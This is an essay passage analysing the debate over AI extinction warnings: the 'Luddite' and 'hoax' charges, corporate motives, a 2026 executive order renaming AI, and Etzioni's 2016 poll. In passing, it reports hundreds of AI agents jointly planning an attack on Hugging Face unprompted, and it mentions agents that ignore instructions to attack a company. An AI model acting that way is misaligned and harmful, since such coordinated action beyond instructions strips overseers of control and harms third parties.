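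That December, ITIF (2015) announced ten nominees for its annual Luddite Award, a mock honour for those who had most obstructed innovation. First on the list were "alarmists", including Musk and Hawking, who predicted an AI apocalypse. Others were campaigners for a ban on killer robots, American states that had banned red-light cameras, and a paper industry that opposed electronic labels. Raw Story's *Tech think-tank calls Tesla's Elon Musk a 'luddite'* (2015) quotes the think tank's definition of a Luddite as "someone who seeks to hold back the introduction of new technologies". A year earlier, the award had gone to four states that stopped Musk's company Tesla from selling cars directly to customers.

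In the report that accompanied the nominations, ITIF (2015) wrote that neo-Luddites no longer wield sledgehammers but "something much more powerful: bad ideas". Gizmodo Australia quotes Atkinson as saying that it was premature to worry about AI because fully autonomous systems were "more like a century than a decade" away. The Kurzweil Library's *AI 'alarmists' nominated for 2015 'Luddite Award'* (2015) quotes his warning that a negative campaign could "dry up funding for AI research", except for research on controlling AI. He thought no legislator would want to be remembered as the godfather of the technology that destroyed the human race.

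Russell and Tegmark (2015) replied on 24 December in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites*. They pointed out that thousands of AI researchers had signed open letters supporting safety research or opposing autonomous weapons, and said it was odd to call these people enemies of AI. They also noted that Musk had landed a rocket only days before. Turing and Norbert Wiener, the founder of control theory, had also warned about superhuman machines, and if they were Luddites too, "then the word has lost its meaning". Russell and Tegmark wrote that their aim was to ensure that AI research could continue, not to slow it. They compared themselves to the biologists and chemists who had supported bans on biological and chemical weapons without harming biology or chemistry.

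On 19 January 2016 ITIF announced that the alarmists had won with 27% of a public vote, the largest share among ten nominees. The announcement didn't give the number of voters. Bolton (2016), in *'Artificial intelligence alarmists' like Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking*, wrote that the nominations had not named Musk and Hawking directly, but that the December announcement had.

Atkinson then withdrew most of the insult. "Do we think either of them personally are Luddites? No, of course not," he said. He added that Musk probably invested as much in AI research, including safety research, as anyone. But he objected that talk of "summoning the demon" frightened policymakers and the public, which would discourage investment and give "aid and comfort" to people who really were against technology. He could be right about these effects even if every warning were true.

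### What happened to the money

Atkinson's prediction about funding was badly wrong. According to Stanford University's AI Index, companies' worldwide investment in AI grew about thirteenfold between 2014 and 2024, to $252 billion. His prediction also covered legislators, but federal research money didn't dry up either. The White House put unclassified federal spending on AI research at about $1.1 billion for 2015, and later official counts, which used somewhat different methods, were higher. Research on controlling AI, which he expected would continue to be funded, received a small fraction of what companies spent on building it.

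There is some evidence that the warnings increased investment in AI, though he could say that it would have grown even faster without them, and nobody can rule that out. Musk and his partners started OpenAI in December 2015 partly because they were worried about AI, and $1 billion was pledged to it. Russell and Tegmark cited the pledges as proof that funding was safe, though by OpenAI's later account only about $135 million arrived as donations. In 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had probably done more than anyone to speed up AGI, by getting many people interested in it, helping DeepMind find funding and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was partly teasing him, but a person who believes that a machine could become more powerful than any other invention may decide to build it first.

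Atkinson also expected a backlash that would halt progress. Politicians now propose bans and protesters gather outside AI companies, but this backlash came after a decade of rapid progress, and AI products probably did more to provoke it than the warnings of 2015.

His forecast of a century is still open, since a decade later people can argue about whether any system has "full autonomy". But hundreds of OpenAI's agents planned an attack together for days without anyone asking them to, which makes his forecast look like a poor basis for policy.

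### From Zuckerberg to Thiel

Mark Zuckerberg made a friendlier version of the charge in 2017, during a public argument with Musk. He said that anyone arguing against AI was "arguing against safer cars" and against better diagnoses for the sick. Etzioni, who surveyed AI researchers about superintelligence in 2016, likewise complained that predictions of doom often leave out the medical errors and car accidents that AI could prevent.

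Russell thought the people making this charge had the argument backwards. If AI had no benefits, nobody would build it and there would be no danger to discuss. And if people fail to deal with the risks, they may not get the benefits. His example was nuclear power, whose growth collapsed after the Chernobyl accident. Between 1991 and 2010, the world added about a tenth as much net nuclear capacity a year as it had just before the accident.

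The example of nuclear power also supports the other side. Burning coal kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power does, even with Chernobyl included. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that Germany's decision to close its reactors caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution. Accidents can deprive people of a technology's benefits, as Russell says, but so can fear out of proportion to the accidents.

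In his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called the fear of AI a moral panic, like earlier panics over electric light, cars and radio. He conceded that a panic can contain a legitimate concern, but thought that hysteria makes serious problems harder to deal with. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published that October, he blamed excessive caution for the failure to build more nuclear power stations. He described "existential risk" as one of the names for a long campaign to demoralise society, and wrote that letting people die when AI could have saved them was "a form of murder".

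If AI can save lives, some people will die because of a delay. Suppose a year's delay would cause 10 million deaths. With about 8 billion people alive, the delay would still prevent more deaths on average than it caused if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than about an eighth of a percentage point. Andreessen would answer that the chance is already nearly zero, because in his view a machine has no more will to kill people than a toaster. That answer depends on the third premise of the case for risk. His charge of murder therefore depends on whether AI is dangerous, and does nothing to settle that question.

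The investor Peter Thiel went much further in four private lectures in San Francisco in 2025. According to a news agency's report on leaked recordings, carried by SpaceDaily, he said on 15 September that the Antichrist of the 21st century is "a Luddite who wants to stop all science". He gave the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky as examples. He thought the Antichrist of earlier centuries would have been a mad scientist. Newser's *Peter Thiel Has Thoughts on the Antichrist* reports that he also called such people "legionnaires of the Antichrist". Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is Someone Like This AI Doomer* reports that he had once funded Yudkowsky's work.

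*EA as Antichrist*, a post on a forum for effective altruists (people who try to do good by careful calculation), sets out the argument behind the theology. Its premises are that the Antichrist will promise peace and safety but deliver a stagnant world state, and that AI is the only promising way out of stagnation. The conclusion is that people who demand worldwide control of AI are helping to build the machinery of a tyranny, whether they mean to or not.

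Thiel has kept developing the idea. He gave further talks behind closed doors in Paris (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Peter Thiel warns the Antichrist and apocalypse are linked*). By July, he had repeated the lectures in Rome and co-written two essays for the religious journal *First Things* (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*). They draw on a 1900 story by the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov, whose Antichrist is a charming humanitarian and pacifist. Lichtenberg mainly objects that the theory shuts down debate, since nobody can discuss a regulation in good faith with people they believe serve the devil.

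A world government that used safety as its excuse would be a real danger, and a secular reader can worry about it as much as Thiel does. But this is an objection to only one remedy. If a treaty were oppressive and the machine it banned were also deadly, people would need a better treaty. Nuclear inspection is a reassuring precedent, because international inspectors have checked nuclear sites since the late 1950s without this leading to a world government. Monitoring AI could be more intrusive, though, because computer chips are in far more places than enriched uranium.

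The description of Yudkowsky as trying to stop all science is wrong. He wants to stop the development of more powerful general AI, but he has argued for using biotechnology to make people more intelligent.

Elsewhere, "Luddite" seems to have become somewhat less of an insult by 2026. In *Get with the times*, Bowman (2026) told public radio listeners that the Luddites were less backward-looking than their reputation suggests. Some critics of the technology industry want to reclaim the name, as in Salon's *It's time to reclaim the Luddite* (2026). People who want to insult safety advocates now often say "doomer" instead, and Amodei reports that people have accused his company of "doomerism".

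### The argument in four steps

Whichever word the critics use, most of them rely on an argument like this one.

1. Safety advocates are afraid of AI.
2. Their fear comes from ignorance of the technology.
3. Earlier fears of new technologies proved wrong.
4. So this fear is wrong too.

The first step confuses fear of what one kind of machine might do with fear of technology as a whole. Russell compares the charge to accusing nuclear engineers of Luddism when they point out that someone needs to control the reaction. The comparison works well against Zuckerberg, because a nuclear engineer who talks about meltdowns is not "against electricity". It works less well as evidence that the danger is real, because engineers can calculate how a reactor will behave and have seen several fail, whereas nobody has yet built a superintelligence.

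Many of the people who worry about AI know the field well, so ignorance is a poor explanation for their concern. Russell co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, and he lists Turing, Wiener, Good and Marvin Minsky among those who raised concerns. Since he made that list, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award with LeCun for their work on deep learning, have also raised concerns. Many other people do fear AI because of films. Expertise also doesn't show who is right, since LeCun knows as much about neural networks as Hinton does.

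The argument's historical step is the most persuasive, because many past fears were foolish. Victorian doctors worried that railway travel would damage the brain, and later critics thought comic books would turn children into criminals. Someone who knew nothing about AI except that people feared it could reasonably start by guessing that they were exaggerating.

But the list of foolish fears is selective, because people enjoy retelling the panics that came to nothing and forget the warnings that were right. The physician Alice Hamilton was right in 1925 when she warned that lead in petrol would poison the public. Oil companies sold leaded petrol anyway, and the last country to stop selling it for cars did so in 2021. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland were also right in 1974 when they warned that the gases in spray cans and refrigerators would damage the ozone layer.

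Other fears look foolish only because people acted on them. Steam boilers used to explode often and kill people. They rarely do now, partly because engineers who feared explosions wrote strict rules for building them. Anyone who cites boilers as a harmless technology is mistaking the engineers' success for evidence that their fears were unfounded.

Nobody would be left, also, to record that a fear of extinction had come true. Suppose 1,000 planets each invent ten technologies, and each invention has a 10% chance of killing all the inhabitants. About 349 planets survive all ten. Historians on each of these planets can truthfully write that ten fears in a row did not come true, but an eleventh invention with the same risk will still kill everyone on about 35 of them.

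A clean record is still some evidence of safety. Add another 1,000 planets where no invention ever kills everyone. All of these survive, so safe planets make up about 74% of the survivors, compared with half of the planets at the start. Philosophers dispute whether survivors are entitled to reason this way. If they are, someone who doesn't know which kind of surviving planet they live on should estimate a 2.6% chance (26% × 10%) that the eleventh invention kills everyone. That is much lower than 10%, but few people would board an aeroplane with a 2.6% chance of crashing.

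Past false alarms don't show that the alarm about AI is false, because even a long series of them leaves some chance that the next alarm is real. After fifty false alarms, that chance is 1 in 52, or about 2%, by a common rule of thumb that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed. The rule also assumes that the next case resembles the earlier ones. People disagree about AI largely because it can make plans, unlike looms, railways and comic books.

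### What safety advocates have asked for

The Luddite label is harder to dismiss because safety advocates' requests have varied a great deal since 2015. Tegmark's Future of Life Institute organised public letters in 2015, 2023 and 2025. Soares and Yudkowsky wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025, and Amodei published two essays on slowing AI down in the autumn of 2026.

| Date | Who asked | What they asked for |
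|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Signatories including Russell, Musk and Hawking | More research on making AI reliable and beneficial |
| July 2015 | AI and robotics researchers, with Hawking, Musk and others | A ban on offensive weapons that choose targets without meaningful human control |
| March 2023 | Signatories including Russell, Tegmark, Bengio and Musk | A pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 |
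| September 2025 | Yudkowsky and Soares | An international halt to the development of more powerful general AI |
| October 2025 | Signatories including Russell, Hinton and Bengio | A prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it |
| September 2026 | Amodei | Slower progress, with outside evaluators inside AI companies and agreements between companies and governments |
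| November 2026 | Amodei | Laws that include speed limits on recursive self-improvement |

In December 2015 Russell and Tegmark wrote that the goal was not to slow AI research. Just over seven years later, both signed a letter asking companies to pause the largest training runs for six months, and asking governments to step in if the companies refused. Soares moved further, from telling the panel in Washington that nobody was calling for an end to AI to proposing in his book that large collections of advanced chips be outlawed outside international supervision. Atkinson could fairly say that he had foreseen this shift.

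However, a change of policy is not evidence that the earlier statements were insincere, because someone can see no need for restrictions while a danger is distant and want them once it is closer. In 2015 the best-known AI products were assistants such as Siri, and no program had beaten a top professional at Go. Russell had already told the panel that year that researchers should be able to stop before things got out of hand, and by 2023 he evidently thought that point was closer.

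The requests are also narrower than "stop AI". The signatories of the 2023 letter wrote that they did not want a pause in AI development in general, only a step back from a race towards ever larger models. The 2025 statement applies to superintelligence and would not restrict a cancer-screening program or a self-driving car. Russell said it was not a ban in the usual sense but a demand for adequate safety measures. That description is generous, since the statement calls for a "prohibition", although it includes conditions for lifting it.

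The Luddite label fits Amodei worst. He runs one of the leading AI companies and thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He wants to slow down because AI has begun to speed up its own development and because of the attack on Hugging Face. But he would not halt training, and he expects that progress "will still seem fast". He agrees with critics of the 2023 letter that a pause made little sense then. He writes that the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones, and that studying them would have been like studying human psychology by "performing experiments on bacteria". He thinks today's models are good enough to learn from, and that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

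*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei gives three reasons: authoritarian states might build it first, its benefits are great, and he believes it can be made safe. He openly disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares on this, but a critic who calls everyone worried about AI a Luddite would have to call all three Luddites.

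Other executives were divided. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, reports that Altman and Musk responded favourably to the first essay. Karpf agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but doesn't think the industry should be trusted to regulate itself. Huang opposed any slowdown and told a conference in San Francisco, "Run as fast as you can," according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026).

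### Opposing a technology

Several of these people now fit ITIF's definition of a Luddite as someone who seeks to hold back a new technology. Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop general AI from becoming more powerful. Many of the protesters who gathered outside OpenAI's headquarters in March 2026 to demand a pause want the same, at least for a time. The signatories of the 2025 statement oppose superintelligence until someone can show that it is safe. It would be misleading to describe all of them as supporters of AI who only want it built well.

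But the definition leaves out the important part of the insult, that the person is being foolish. Most people oppose some technology. ACM Ubiquity's *Spike those "Luddite" Awards*, a reply to ITIF on a computing society's blog, asks whether the people who supported treaties on nuclear weapons and the ozone layer were Luddites too. The 1987 ozone treaty restricted an entire family of useful chemicals, and every country eventually joined it. Its supporters were right, whether or not they liked chemistry, because the chemicals were destroying the ozone layer and substitutes were available.

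A ban on superintelligence would be a bad idea if such a machine is impossible or harmless, if the ban would only give the lead to somebody worse, or if enforcing it would require a tyranny. Critics have arguments for each of these claims, and some of the arguments are strong, but calling safety advocates Luddites doesn't strengthen them.

The historical comparison supports the critics less than they would like. The croppers lost their trade within a generation, much as they had predicted. Later generations were far richer because of the machines, and most people today would not want the Luddites to have won. That judgement is easy to make because later generations lived to benefit, whereas people who fear extinction from AI worry that there might be no later generations this time.

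## The charge that the warnings are a hoax or a sales pitch

People who call safety advocates Luddites usually accept that the advocates believe their own warnings. Other critics think the warnings are insincere, or that somebody is paying for them. These critics suggest four main motives.

1. The warnings advertise AI, because a machine that could kill everyone must be powerful enough to help run a business.
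2. They distract people from the harm AI is already doing.
3. They invite rules that only a few large companies could meet, which would shut out smaller rivals.
4. They belong to a political campaign, which rich donors fund in order to bring AI under government control.

Some critics accuse AI companies of using the warnings to advertise, distract the public or hold back rivals. Others call the warnings a political campaign, and often see the companies as its victims.

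### Critics on the left and the right

In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* (October 2026), the science writer Philip Ball calls extinction by AI a story that the industry has imposed on everyone else. He thinks technology companies have spent years cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose creations nobody else can understand, and that journalists have let the companies set the terms of the debate. He doesn't want to argue about the probability of extinction because he thinks the debate is framed wrongly.

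Ball doesn't call the executives liars, since he says they "now seem to believe this myth themselves". He also points out that Bostrom and Hawking gave the same warnings years ago. That is a problem for his account, because neither of them had an AI product to sell. The industry may well have exploited an older fear, as Ball suggests, but that doesn't settle whether the fear is justified.

James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, notes in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (December 2025) that the people who talk most loudly about superintelligence are the ones building it. He calls superintelligence "a quasi-political forecast" that owes little to scientific consensus. His main complaint is that once people accept AGI as inevitable, they stop asking whether anyone should build it, and a small group of technologists gets to decide the future.

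This is a fair criticism of executives who say that somebody will build superintelligence anyway. It doesn't apply to Yudkowsky and Soares, or to the signatories of the 2025 statement against superintelligence, who all say that nobody should build it for now.

On the right, according to Basu's *I am the Hoax Buster* (2026), Sacks has blamed a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden administration officials. *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026), from the libertarian magazine Reason, makes a different complaint, that fear of superintelligence is leading to decisions that make AI less transparent and concentrate it in fewer hands. This complaint could be true even if everyone who gives the warnings is sincere.

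The left-wing and right-wing accounts are hard to combine, because Ball and O'Sullivan think the fear helps AI companies, while Sacks thinks the companies' opponents are using it against them.

### From Coxon's resignation to the White House lunch

The dispute became a national political issue in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, supported him and put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years above 10%. Hinton told the BBC that 10% seemed a reasonable estimate, but that nobody really knew how to estimate the risk.

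*The men building AI want us to fear it* (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026) reports that Amodei responded that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. On 12 September, Amodei published his essay on slowing AI down, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis expressed support.

President Trump answered in a series of posts on 14 September that the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity "is a HOAX", according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). He called himself the "Hoax Buster" and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He also said there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that pleased only China.

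That same day, Huang was being interviewed on stage at a Los Angeles summit held by the podcast that Sacks co-hosts when Trump phoned him. Huang put the call on speaker, and Trump assured the audience that "the robots will not be taking over", as Basu reports. The week before, Sacks and his co-hosts had suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop", connected with the coming elections and with competition from open-source AI.

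On 29 September Trump invited the heads of the leading AI companies to lunch at the White House. *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei’s AI warnings at the White House* (Stan, 2026) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report, based on unnamed sources, that Huang and other executives asked Amodei about his public warnings and that he replied that it was important to be honest.

Just before this exchange, the executives had agreed to sign a statement of principles that Zuckerberg had drafted. *Trump Executive Order Bans "AI" for "Super Intelligence"* (Mills, 2026) lists the signatories as Amodei, Huang, Musk, Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. They promised to monitor their most advanced models, let independent assessors review that monitoring, and have their boards oversee risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The accord has no legal force, though Trump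 called it "morally binding".

The lunch counts against the idea that the whole industry is behind the warnings. Few companies gain more from enthusiasm about AI than Nvidia, yet its chief executive asked Amodei to explain himself. A single company could still be exaggerating for its own reasons.

### The renaming of AI

Trump signed the order renaming AI "Super Intelligence" on the day of the lunch. He had proposed the change at the United Nations a week earlier, saying "artificial" made the technology sound fake. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reports that he then asked his Truth Social followers to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". The first got 65% of more than 50,000 votes.

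In *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding*, Lawler (2026) explains the renaming of AI as "super intelligence" as an attempt to counter public hostility to AI and data centres. Huang led the effort among executives. He has started calling data centres "super intelligence factories", and he corrected himself when he slipped and said "AI" at the White House. Lawler also cites a YouGov poll that asked which term was better, in which 53% of respondents chose "artificial intelligence" and 9% chose "super intelligence". Those were the only two options, so the poll couldn't show whether anyone wanted a new name.

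The order covers new letters, websites, reports and policy documents but leaves existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants unchanged, according to the law firm Wiley in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had 60 days to draft a definition of Super Intelligence for Congress and to say whether it should replace the legal definition of AI.

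Officials adopted the name unevenly. In early October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). On 13 November, after a failure had grounded every flight in the country, a reporter asked the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, whether AI might be responsible. "We call it 'SI' around here, remember," Mullin replied. Hendrix thought Mullin might have been joking (2026, *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*).

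Kratsios's 60 days ran out on 28 November. On 4 December Trump praised the new name again, but added that "sometimes it might be too super" and "we have to be a little bit careful with that". On 6 December Giella found that people were still confused about what the term meant, and that some federal agencies still said "AI".

The order gave a new meaning to a term researchers already used, as Croxton (2026) pointed out in *'Super Intelligence'* a week before Trump signed it. This could confuse the argument about risk. An official can now say truthfully that Americans have used Super Intelligence for years without it taking over the world, but that is no evidence of what a machine that meets Bostrom's definition would do.

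The first of the four charges also fits the new name better than it fits most warnings. If exaggerating the power of AI is a way to sell it, "super intelligence" is a better slogan than "this may kill you", because it conveys the power without the danger.

### Does fear sell AI?

Critics have an example of a warning that worked as publicity. In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but held back the full version, saying people might use it to produce fake news and spam. Newspapers around the world reported that the company had built an AI too dangerous to release. OpenAI released the full version that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2 now looks very weak. The warning probably made the company better known than the model alone would have.

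But a warning about misuse differs from a warning about loss of control. A customer might be impressed that a program writes text convincing enough for criminals to want it. Few customers want to hear that a program might ignore their instructions and attack another company. Amodei warned in September about agents that do this.

Investors didn't treat his essay as good news either. ABC News reports that stocks slipped on the first morning of trading after it appeared, because slower AI development would mean less demand for chips and construction materials. One morning's fall in prices is evidence, though weak, that the essay wasn't a sales pitch.

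Over a longer period, the warnings may well have helped AI companies raise money, as Altman suggested when he credited Yudkowsky with speeding up AGI. But Yudkowsky wants to halt the industry, so this was certainly not his purpose. Warnings can therefore benefit the industry without being meant to promote it.

### Do the warnings distract people?

The distraction argument relies on the fact that attention is limited. A newspaper that gives a page to human extinction can't use that page for plagiarism, biased software or the water data centres consume.

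Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested whether warnings about existential risk distract people from AI's immediate harms. Their three experiments, published in 2025, involved more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a threat to human existence, while others read about its immediate harms, its benefits or nothing of the kind. The headlines about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. In every group, people remained more concerned about the immediate harms.

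Reading a few headlines in a survey is different from reading months of news coverage, and the experiments didn't measure how legislators spend their time. A committee that holds a hearing on extinction may hold one fewer hearing on plagiarism. Still, people who say the warnings distract the public should be able to show it, and the best test so far found no such effect.

In *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, the journalist Judd Legum (2026) makes a related charge that is easier to check. He calls the remedies in Amodei's essay "relatively toothless" and sees no real sign that Anthropic is holding back its own models. Amodei can answer that he asked companies to slow down together, because a company that slows down alone may fall behind less careful rivals. That answer is reasonable but also convenient, since it lets every company call for restraint without holding back its own models.

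### Do the warnings shut out rivals?

Trump asked in a post when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. He meant to show that Amodei and Altman were behaving absurdly. People who suspect the companies want to shut out rivals would reply that regulation might not bankrupt them.

If a new law made every AI developer pay $20 million a year for safety audits, a company with $20 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.1% of it on them. A start-up with $50 million in revenue would spend 40% and probably close. The large company could therefore gain from the law by losing a competitor. In 2023, Ng and LeCun accused big AI companies of spreading fear to gain this kind of advantage, and in particular of wanting rules against open-source AI, which anyone can download and run.

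Lawmakers can avoid much of this problem by exempting small companies. California's 2025 law on advanced AI, which Anthropic endorsed, applies its strictest requirements only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Under such a law, the start-up in the example would pay little or nothing.

However, an exemption for small companies doesn't help with open-source AI. A law against releasing dangerous models for download favours companies that keep their models on their own computers, whatever the size of their rivals. Anthropic and OpenAI mostly keep their best models there, so they have an interest in such a law. But there is also an honest reason to want such a law, because nobody can withdraw a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

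The economist Bruce Yandle described this kind of alliance in 1983, using the example of laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because they could sell more illegal alcohol when the shops were shut. Andreessen applied the comparison to AI in his 2023 essay, casting the executives who want regulation as the bootleggers. The comparison is useful, but it doesn't show whether the law is a good one, because the bootleggers' profits are no evidence that the Baptists were wrong about alcohol.

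Tobacco is an even closer parallel and provides an answer to Trump's question. Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette company, supported the 2009 law that let the Food and Drug Administration regulate tobacco. Its competitors called the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act" because limits on advertising would make it harder for them to win customers from the leading brand. They may have been right about Philip Morris's motives, but those motives don't change the fact that cigarettes cause cancer.

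### Alexander's three replies

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (15 October 2026) called the stories about corporate motives "clearly false". He gave three reasons: experts without ties to AI companies are just as worried, the companies' leaders were worried before they had companies, and such a plot would be incredibly stupid.

For the first reason, Alexander cites a survey of AI researchers, most of them academics, and then several people who had something to lose. Hinton left Google in 2023 to talk about the dangers. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although this could have cost him about $2 million in shares. Coxon probably gave up millions. Alexander adds that LeCun, who isn't worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

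These examples make it very unlikely that corporate profit explains the warnings in general. But the independent critics have closer ties to the companies than Alexander suggests. He writes that neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, though Hinton had worked for Google for ten years before he resigned. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, led Anthropic's first large round of investment in 2021. He had funded safety research for years before that, so the investment can't explain his concern, but a sceptic is entitled to know about it.

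Alexander's second reason is the strongest. He links to a 62-page record of an October 2013 debate about AI risk between Amodei, Yudkowsky and others, held before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, Amodei said on a podcast that he hoped rival AI developers could be made to cooperate on safety, which is close to what he proposed nine years later. Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before he and his partners announced OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival.

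A motive that appeared in 2021 can't have caused a belief that someone already held in 2013. Amodei's belief seems to have come first and led to the company. But a person can be sincere about a danger and still choose the timing, emphasis and remedy that suit his business. The records from 2013 and 2015 are good evidence against a hoax but weaker evidence about whether any particular proposal is fair to competitors.

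The third reason, that the plot would be stupid, is strongest against the claim that the warnings are advertising. The warnings have helped turn voters against data centres, and ABC News notes that the Pentagon has tried to label Anthropic a security risk. A company that wanted only to sell software would do better to say its product was safe. But companies sometimes adopt bad strategies, and seeking rules that hurt rivals isn't obviously a bad one, as Philip Morris found. So Alexander seems right that the warnings didn't begin as a corporate plot, but it is too strong to call it "clearly false" that companies sometimes use them to their advantage.

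### Who was behind the backlash

Some safety advocates in turn say that paid interests are behind the attacks on them. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, tried to test this with data from X. He used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts and identify dozens of accounts attacking people who warn about AI. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, which included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", tying AI safety to the "woke left", criticising METR, and arguing that existing liability law made new regulation unnecessary.

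All nine had been around for some time and rose sharply just after Coxon resigned. Johnston traced much of the activity to accounts linked to the White House, the AI industry and industry-funded political groups. They included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the podcast that Sacks co-hosts, and Leading the Future, a political fund that started in 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. He also found prolific critics with no known ties to the industry, and a few on the left who dismissed the warnings as hype.

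Johnston isn't neutral. He founded the Midas Project, a nonprofit that campaigns for tougher oversight of AI companies, and OpenAI subpoenaed it in 2025.

The study supports only limited conclusions, because Johnston picked the accounts for spreading the attacks and doesn't compare them with other people who post about AI. Suppose 40% of the accounts had ties to the industry. That would be striking if only 5% of all frequent posters on AI had such ties, but it would mean little if 40% did. Many people who post about AI all day do work in the field.

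The timing is ambiguous too. A coordinated campaign would produce a sudden rise in all nine lines of attack, but so would a thread with 173 million views, because people argue about whatever is in the news. Posts in support of Coxon must also have risen that week. To show coordination, Johnston would need evidence such as shared drafts, payments or instructions.

He shows that people with money at stake were among the loudest critics of the warnings. He also concedes that many well-funded groups promote the warnings, and writes that the accusation fits the accusers "just as much as it fits their targets". Anthropic, for example, gave $20 million in February 2026 to a political group that supports AI regulation.

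### What a financial interest shows

Samrat X and Sharma sort people into those who believe AI may kill everyone, those who think the executives are trying to fool the public, and those who don't know. They propose a fourth group, who believe both that AI may kill everyone and that the executives may be trying to fool the public.

That position is consistent, because a speaker's interest affects only how much his word is worth as evidence. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that the danger is serious, and then hears Huang call it overblown. Huang sells the chips, so he might well say this whatever the truth is. If there is a 90% chance that he would say it when the danger is slight, and an 80% chance when it is serious, the listener's estimate should fall only to

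(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 18%

The same holds for an executive who profits from warnings. If he would warn 90% of the time when the danger is serious and 80% of the time when it is slight, his warning should raise the estimated chance of serious danger from 20% to only about 22%.

In these examples, an interest can at most make the testimony worthless, which would leave the listener at 20%. Someone who learns that Amodei benefits from his warnings has a reason to ignore them but no reason to think that AI is safe. Likewise, Huang's interest in selling chips isn't evidence that AI is dangerous. The same applies to Sacks and LeCun, who also have money at stake.

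Testimony is more credible when the speaker gives something up to offer it, so Coxon's resignation is good evidence that he believes what he wrote. It is weaker evidence that he is right, since companies with thousands of employees nearly always have a few who expect the worst, and the public hears mostly about those who leave. The number of their colleagues who agree with them matters more. Johnston reports that in July, two months before Coxon resigned, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies had backed the idea of pacing AI development.

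The speaker's interest matters most when nobody else can check the claim. Outsiders have examined the records of the attack on Hugging Face, so people can judge what the agents did without trusting Amodei or Huang. But outsiders could not check much of Anthropic's November announcement about its future models, and the company made the announcement while preparing to sell shares.

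## Is the risk taken too lightly or too seriously?

Any one researcher may be biased or mistaken, so both sides appeal to what researchers as a group believe. An early public quarrel over such an appeal, in 2016, was about a one-question poll.

### Etzioni's poll

In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, gave 193 of its fellows Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked them, on Etzioni's behalf, when people would achieve it. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 fellows (41%) replied.

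| When will we achieve superintelligence? | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% |
| In 10 to 25 years | 7.5% |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% |
| Never | 25% |

Etzioni concluded that few experts consider AI a threat to humanity. He reasoned that anything more than 25 years away is "beyond the foreseeable horizon", and so counted 92.5% of the fellows as agreeing with him.

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Russell objected in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it was dangerous. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" in the poll, so Etzioni counted him as unworried. By the same logic, they wrote, people should ignore climate change. They said Etzioni could just as easily have announced that 75% of experts think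 superintelligent AI is inevitable.

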